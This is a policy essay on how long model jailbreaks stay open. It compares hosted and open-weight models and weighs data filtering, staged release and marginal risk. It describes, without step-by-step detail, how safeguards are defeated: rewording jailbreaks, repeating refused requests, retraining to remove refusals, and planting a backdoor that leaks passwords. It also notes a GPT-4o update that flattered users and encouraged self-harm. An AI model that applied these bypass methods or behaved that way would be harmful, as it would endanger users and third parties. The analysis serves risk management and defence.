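When a software maker corrects a faulty line of code, every exploit that depended on it normally stops working, but a jailbreak has no single faulty line to correct. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they used because they expected providers to have patched the exact wordings in circulation. They write that the underlying trick still works in a newly constructed jailbreak. Their 67 basic techniques combine into more than 100 million variants, too many for a provider to block one wording at a time.

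According to Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

A technique's window can therefore close while the window for its whole class keeps reopening. If a provider takes one day to notice and block each variant, and attackers then take two days to find the next, some variant works a third of the time. If attackers take 20 days, the share falls to about 5%. If they still take two days but the provider responds in half a day, the share falls only to 20%. Making the next variant harder to find can reduce exposure more than responding faster, so the result for altered attacks in Peng's benchmark matters more than the result for familiar attacks.

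Every update also risks blocking more harmless requests, much as Beattie and his co-authors worried that a patch might break a server. A software maker can withdraw a bad patch, but a classifier with a wide safety margin is working as intended when it refuses a programmer's harmless request, so providers have to reduce those refusals later. Anthropic did so for Fable 5's biology safeguards by revising the classifier's rules and training data, after which it flagged far fewer harmless questions. A serious report creates immediate pressure to tighten a safeguard, while pressure to relax it builds over months.

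Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. If one company repairs its model and a confidentiality agreement stops the researcher from warning the others, their models remain vulnerable. Nappa and colleagues found the same problem in applications that shared code.

### When one success is enough

Counting days of exposure suits harms that accumulate, such as fraud or spam, where twice as many days cause roughly twice the damage. It suits a weapon recipe badly, because an attacker who has obtained the recipe once does not need the jailbreak again. Peng and colleagues likewise expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm, and warn against relying on it alone when a single answer could do great harm.

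The next figures are illustrations, not estimates. Let attackers get r successes a day on average, at random times, while a jailbreak is open. The chance of at least one success in t days is

1 − e^(−rt)

With r = 0.1, one success every ten days on average, the chances are as follows.

| Window | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 10% |
| 7 days | 0.7 | 50% |
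| 30 days | 3 | 95% |

Cutting the window from 30 days to seven removes 77% of the expected successes, but the chance of at least one success falls only from 95% to 50%. To keep that chance below 1%, the provider would have to notice and close the jailbreak within about two and a half hours.

Closing a jailbreak faster reduces risk much more if an attacker needs several successes. OpenAI designs its safeguards on the view that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, each of which gives it a chance to intervene. Shortening the window from 30 days to seven only halves the risk from a single answer, but it cuts the chance of five successes before the window closes from 18% to less than 0.1%. However, an attacker who saves the results of the first steps can finish the remaining steps with a different jailbreak.

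### Windows that overlap

How often another jailbreak is available depends on how many appear and how long each lasts. As a second illustration, assume that people find 50 new jailbreaks a year for one model, at random times. The average number open at once is then 50 × D/365, where D is the average window in days, and the chance that at least one is open is

1 − e^(−50D/365)

| Average window | Open at once, on average | Share of the time with at least one open |
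|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.14 | 13% |
| 7 days | 0.96 | 62% |
| 30 days | 4.1 | 98% |

If a provider takes a week to fix each jailbreak, its model would thus be vulnerable to a working jailbreak most of the time, even though the provider fixes every one. Someone reading only the repair log might reasonably think the model was safe between incidents.

The mean is the right average here, unlike in the software calculations. If the provider closes 45 of the 50 jailbreaks in one day and the other five take 61 days each, the median window is one day, but the mean is seven days and a jailbreak is still open 62% of the time. A company that published only its median response time would greatly understate its exposure. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would need to publish the slow cases too.

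Real jailbreaks probably don't arrive evenly through the year. Within days of Fable 5's release, there was already one reported to the government and another that Anthropic disputed. If jailbreaks bunch just after a launch, more days later in the year have no open jailbreak, but the total number of days open, summed over all jailbreaks, stays the same.

If the two illustrations are combined over a year, with 50 jailbreaks open for one day each and 0.1 successes a day, attackers would expect five successes, and the chance of at least one would exceed 99%. To keep that chance below 10% through speed alone, the provider would have to close each jailbreak in about half an hour. It could get the same result with one-day windows if jailbreaks were about 50 times rarer, or if each one gave attackers about a fiftieth as many successes per day. For harms that need only one success, safeguards that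 make jailbreaks rare and unreliable in the first place therefore matter more than the speed of repair.

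## 2024–2026: what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights

A company that hosts its model can respond to a jailbreak by changing its own servers. A developer that publishes the model's weights can write the same fix, but each person with a copy decides whether to use it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could withdraw, with gpt-oss-120b, which it has no reliable way to withdraw.

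### Who sets each part of the window

The table lists the quantities that decide how much harm a flaw does, and who sets each one.

| Quantity | Ordinary software | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Victims, researchers or the maker, whoever notices first | The provider, which sees every request | Nobody in particular; the developer depends on outside reports |
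| Time to write a fix | The maker | The provider | The developer, or anyone else who trains a safeguard |
| Deployment rate (β) | Each owner | The provider, almost instantly | Each person with a copy |
| Withdrawal | Each owner, by switching the program off | The provider, for everyone at once | Each person with a copy |
| Attack intensity | Attackers, within the limits of owners' defences | Attackers, within the provider's limits on accounts and requests | Attackers, within the limits of their own computers |
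| Flaws present at release | The maker | The provider | The developer |

A hosted provider sets five of the six factors and limits the sixth. A developer that publishes a model's weights still controls which flaws the model has at release, and it can write fixes, but other people may not apply them.

Publishing a model's weights makes misuse harder to detect because the developer has no logs. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest that a developer can instead watch for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models, monitor altered versions that people post publicly, or build a fingerprint into the weights so that investigators can trace a copy to its source. They acknowledge that most use would remain invisible. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which has a commercial interest in open release because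 it makes the open-weight GLM models.

Publishing a model's weights changes attack intensity because nobody can ban a person who runs the model on their own computer. When UK AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times. On a private copy, a person with a 1% chance of success per attempt can try 500 times without anyone noticing, which gives them a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

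### When the attacker has to install the fix

Nearly everything in the software models assumes that the owner of a vulnerable machine wants the patch. Owners delay because patches are inconvenient or risky, but a break-in harms them. Someone who uses a downloaded model to plan an attack benefits from the flaw and will not install the fix, so β is zero for that copy. In the exposure formula, N·(d + 1/β), 1/β then has no upper limit, and the exposure over any T days is N·T.

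Suppose 1,000 people run copies of a model, 990 of them honestly and ten to commit crimes. The developer releases a fix, and all 990 honest users install it within a day. The harm continues, because the ten criminals were doing all the damage and still have the unfixed model. Together, their copies add ten days of exposure for each day they keep them. The 99% deployment rate, which would be excellent for ordinary software, doesn't show whether the harm has fallen.

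Some misuse of open-weight models goes through legitimate companies that run the models as online services, and these companies' classifiers can block criminal customers. Blocked customers then have to find a less careful service or run the model themselves. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits who can do it. But one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of open-weight text models retrained to disable their safeguards.

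The zero applies only to flaws that harm somebody other than the person running the model. If hidden text on a web page can hijack a company's AI agent, the company is the victim and wants the fix. For those flaws, an open-weight model is like ordinary software, and its owners are just as slow to install fixes. Tse and colleagues note that many products may be built on one open model, so a single flaw affects them all, and each product's developer has to adopt the fix separately.

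### Patches for people who want them

Honest deployers can apply small fixes without downloading a new model. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) say that major releases typically come once or twice a year, and they design a safety patch that a vendor could send to customers in between.

The patch is a list of numbers that the customer's software places in front of every input. It takes up the space of 50 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, but the numbers don't correspond to actual words. For the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the patch adds about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. The model's own weights do not change.

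Arif and colleagues trained each patch in two stages. They first collected answers from a safer model and adjusted the patch until the original model tended to give similar ones. They then used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, to train the patch to make the safer answer more likely. The first stage alone brought only limited safety gains, and the second alone made the text less fluent. The vendor needs the safer model's answers but not its weights.

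They tested patches for toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests in several families of small models. The patches brought the models close to the safer ones while keeping the text about as fluent. A plain written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses", helped much less.

So a developer can repair an open-weight model for customers who want the repair. But a customer has to add this patch to each input and can leave it out. The patch can keep a company from giving its own customers embarrassing or harmful answers, but it cannot restrain someone who downloaded the model to get those answers.

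Honest deployers also need to know that a fix or an updated model comes from the real developer. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that advises organisations to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour. The article also reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model using a public dataset and one rented processor. When triggered, the model handed over a project's passwords and keys. Someone who installs an altered copy of a model might therefore be installing a backdoor, in addition to the familiar risk that an update breaks their systems.

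### The race model with nobody patching

Lohn and Jackson's 2022 race between patches and exploits can illustrate what deployment is worth. The table compares their installation delay with two extremes, in which everyone installs the patch instantly or nobody ever does:

| Deployment | Exploitable share on day 55 | Exploitable share on day 365 | Exploitable days per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 144 days on average | 41% | 8.5% | 105 in total |
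| Instant | 8% | 0.3% | 13 in total |
| None | 52% | 79% | 243 in the first year, about 290 in each later year |

If patches are deployed instantly, a system is exploitable only while an exploit exists and a patch does not. On day 55, 15% of flaws still have no patch and 52% have an exploit, so about 8% are exploitable (0.15 × 0.52). If patches are never deployed, the exploitable share is the share of flaws that have an exploit. The 290-day figure assumes that this share stays at its peak of about 80%.

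On day 55, the exploitable shares with ordinary deployment and with none differ by only 11 percentage points, because slow owners have barely begun to patch. After a year, the share without deployment is more than nine times as high as the share with it. A comparison at two months could therefore understate what a developer gives up by publishing weights.

The numbers describe software flaws and are not forecasts for AI models. The rerun probably understates the difference for an open-weight model, because exploits take weeks or months to appear on Lohn and Jackson's curve. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing UK AISI, reports that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. If an exploit exists from the start, the bottom row would be close to 100% on both days. The rerun also makes hosted models look safer than they are, since it starts on the day of disclosure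 and leaves out the time a provider needs to notice a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret.

### If the window never closes

The bottom row implies that if some copies will never receive a fix, the developer has to decide whether the model is safe enough before anyone can download it. That assessment has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), published shortly before the planned release of the model's weights, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, badly protected organisations. Moonshot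 AI, the model's developer, could add stronger refusals to its next version, but not to downloaded copies of this one.

Tse and colleagues conclude from this that developers should set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A host can reduce some of the risk through monitoring and restricted access, but a developer that publishes weights has to consider everything a well-funded team could get out of them by retraining. Z.AI's support for this rule is more persuasive than a similar proposal from a rival that sells only hosted models, because the rule would constrain Z.AI's own products.

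A hosted model has part of the same weakness if the provider lets customers retrain it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that researchers removed safeguards by retraining both GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, and the open-weight Llama 2. It concludes that restricting open weights misses the more fundamental problem. But a host can inspect the customer's training examples, test the retrained model and close the service, so it still has a way to end the window, even if it uses that power badly.

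The argument from permanence is weaker for some kinds of harm, because permanent access to a model does not always mean permanent harm. Suppose an open-weight model can find 100 flaws in widely used programs. Once owners have patched those flaws, the model is much less useful to attackers, even though their copies still work. β therefore applies to the model's targets but not to the model itself. This doesn't hold for instructions for a biological weapon, since nobody can patch the people it would infect. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026), a forum post that admits to some reckless guessing elsewhere, argues convincingly that today's models will be easy to jailbreak in 2035 and that biological capabilities will be as deadly then as now.

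The case for strict assurance before release is therefore strongest for biological and chemical weapons. For cyberattacks, it depends on how quickly owners patch their systems, and many patch slowly or never. The case does not apply to every open model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ widely in capability and risk, and Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier.

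### The gain over tools people already have

An open release or a jailbreak matters less if people can get the same help elsewhere. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm with the release minus the harm that would have happened without it.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 provides unusually direct evidence for this argument. In Anthropic's tests, one of the models that reproduced the reported findings was the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which no government order could have withdrawn. If the tests are right, leaving the jailbreak open added almost no harm, however long it stayed open.

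Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view of the jailbreak after reading a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her. She said Anthropic was not paying her. In an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes, she says Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and that this led to the disputed result after some manual steps. She called this the model "working as intended" for defence.

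By the same reasoning, a permanent release can have a temporary effect. Suppose a developer publishes a model on January 1, and another developer would have published an equally capable one on May 1. People keep the first model forever, but its release gave them that capability only four months earlier.

This is correct for each developer separately but can mislead them as a group. If two developers each expect the other to publish within four months, each can claim that its own release adds only four months. Both then publish, even though perhaps neither model would have become available if both had held back. Small increases in risk can also go unnoticed. If each release makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did, every release looks harmless next to its predecessor, but after ten releases the attack succeeds 2.6 times as often. Tse and colleagues therefore want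 developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

The result also depends on which models are compared. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested the model's knowledge of practical biological work. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model, and two other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, scored about the same. So gpt-oss-120b added very little compared with those two, but it nearly matched the hosted model without the monitoring and bans. A knowledge test does not measure that difference, which would matter to someone planning an attack.

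The Fable 5 case does not justify publishing the most capable models either. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the advanced abilities that only its Mythos models have. UK AISI and CAISI tested such abilities on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most capable models achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target, on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. If only the gain over existing tools counts, a minor jailbreak is therefore excusable, but there is a strong case against publishing the weights of a model that can do what no open model can.

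### The months that hosting buys

Open-weight models eventually catch up with hosted ones, so a provider's control over a capability may last only until someone publishes an equivalent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months.

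In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. For each new open model, the institute found the closed model with the most similar performance and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

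UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best hosted models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. In the exposure formula, this time corresponds to L, the days of grace before exploitation starts, and how much it helps depends on how quickly owners patch. The next table illustrates this, assuming that defenders use a new hosted model to find a flaw on the day the model is released, that the patch comes out the same day, and that attackers cannot use the flaw until an equivalent open model appears.

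| Lag before an open model catches up | Unpatched systems, 144-day average delay | Unpatched systems, 65-day average delay | Unpatched systems, 29-day average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 12% | 1% | almost none |
| 7 months | 23% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 4 months | 43% | 15% | 1.5% |

When owners patch slowly, shortening the lag from ten months to four raises the share of unpatched systems from an eighth to more than two fifths, but the same change hardly matters when they patch in a month on average. These figures are optimistic because makers rarely release a patch on the day someone reports a flaw, as the backlog of open-source flaws that Anthropic reported shows.

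Defenders cannot use the four-month lag to predict when open models will match today's best closed one, because a lag can only be measured afterwards. GLM-5.2 matched models that predate the large jump in ability UK AISI saw in April 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Kimi K3, tested in July, reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, so the lag behind the April models could be longer than four months. UK AISI also says its setup probably understated what open models can do, which would make the true lag shorter.

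A lower price can also shorten the time. UK AISI estimates that one 100-million-token run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker on these networks, but an attacker can run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

If hosting a model only delays attackers, the provider should focus on protecting capabilities that open models do not yet have. Fixing a jailbreak within a day protects people if the jailbreak would have given attackers something new. Once a comparable open model is available, fast fixes mostly protect the provider's reputation and its other customers.

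### What defenders gain from open weights

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, hosted models refused to analyse attack records, so investigators turned to GLM 5.2. The case has become the standard example of how openness helps defenders. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes an executive at the database company Neo4j, who says Hugging Face used open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. A safeguard that cannot distinguish investigators from attackers delays both, and the attackers may already have an alternative.

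Open weights also let an organisation analyse sensitive records without sending them to another company, adapt a model to its own systems, and keep using it if the developer withdraws it. Fable 5's customers lost access in June 2026, but nobody could have cut them off from a model on their own machines. Developers cannot recall a dangerous model once they have published its weights, but this also protects honest users from losing a useful one.

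Researchers benefit too, because some methods of studying how a model works require its weights. UK AISI says its own model transparency team relies on them. Outsiders can test a developer's safety claims and find flaws the developer missed. Attackers can also find flaws this way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring would make a direct search harder.

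Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that visible flaws in open models can also be fixed. He is right about flaws that harm the person running the model. But when the flaw is that a model fails to refuse harmful requests, visibility helps people who want to exploit it, and those people won't install the fix.

Supporters of openness differ on checks before release. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous and that government restrictions would reduce innovation and liberty. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that leading US companies publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, but only after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, the companies would be legally protected from competition law when they cooperate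 on security. The proposal differs from those of more cautious groups mainly in which models would pass.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer that cannot patch a model later can try to build safety into the weights. The most promising method is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Refusal training is much easier to undo, because the knowledge remains in the weights.

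*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the idea on biological weapons. The researchers removed relevant text before training, then tried to teach the finished models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) of this retraining, on 300 million tokens of text. Harmless retraining on encyclopedia articles weakened safeguards that the researchers had added after training, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a review of safety research, describes filtering as over ten times more resistant than methods applied after training.

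Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. They list several further limits:

- A model that knows nothing about a subject can still answer questions about it when the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. Someone running their own copy can connect it to a search engine, and no provider can watch the searches.
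- Filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. When OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, it had little effect, though the available details don't explain why.
- Attack and defence in computer security use much of the same knowledge. Nobody yet knows how to filter out one without losing the other.

The last limit matters most here, because the evidence on how quickly open models catch up is about hacking. A developer could try to keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous while leaving it useful to most doctors, but a model that knows nothing about exploiting software would also be poor at finding flaws to repair.

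Safeguards that withstand 10,000 steps of further training may not be enough, because Casper and colleagues estimate that even several thousand steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text may be harder for an attacker, but researchers have not established how much of an obstacle that is.

Methods that try to make a finished model resist retraining have done worse. Their inventors often claim that they withstand thousands of retraining steps or more, but when other researchers attacked them, the best held for several hundred. A developer that relied on its own test of such a method could overestimate the number of steps it withstands by a factor of ten or more. Tse and colleagues add that some methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge only hide it, and that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples can bring it back.

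### Testing and staged release

Before publishing a model, a developer can also retrain a copy for harmful purposes, measure what the copy can do, and use the result to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. According to Casper and colleagues, no other developer of a leading open-weight model had reported such a test before release. The result is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, since they may have better data, more time or methods invented after the test.

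Z.AI chose a gradual release for its later model GLM-5.3, citing its potential for misuse. Selected security partners tested it first under controlled conditions. Z.AI then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It could monitor use, fix safeguards and withdraw the model until it published the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend gradual release for models whose risk is tolerable only with precautions, and suspension for those that cross a red line.

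How much a hosted trial can achieve depends on how quickly testers run out of flaws to find. Lohn and Jackson's 2022 paper offers a rough guide from software, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. They estimated that a typical programme receives ten reports in a week near the start, and that the weekly number then falls in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the number of weeks. The total after t weeks is

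flaws found = 10 · t^0.6

If jailbreaks followed the same curve, which nobody has shown, a 12-week trial would find about 44. Testers would find another 77 in the following year, because the curve keeps rising, though more slowly. A hosted provider could fix those 77 as they appeared. If the developer published the weights after week 12, each of those jailbreaks would keep working on every copy whose owner wanted it to.
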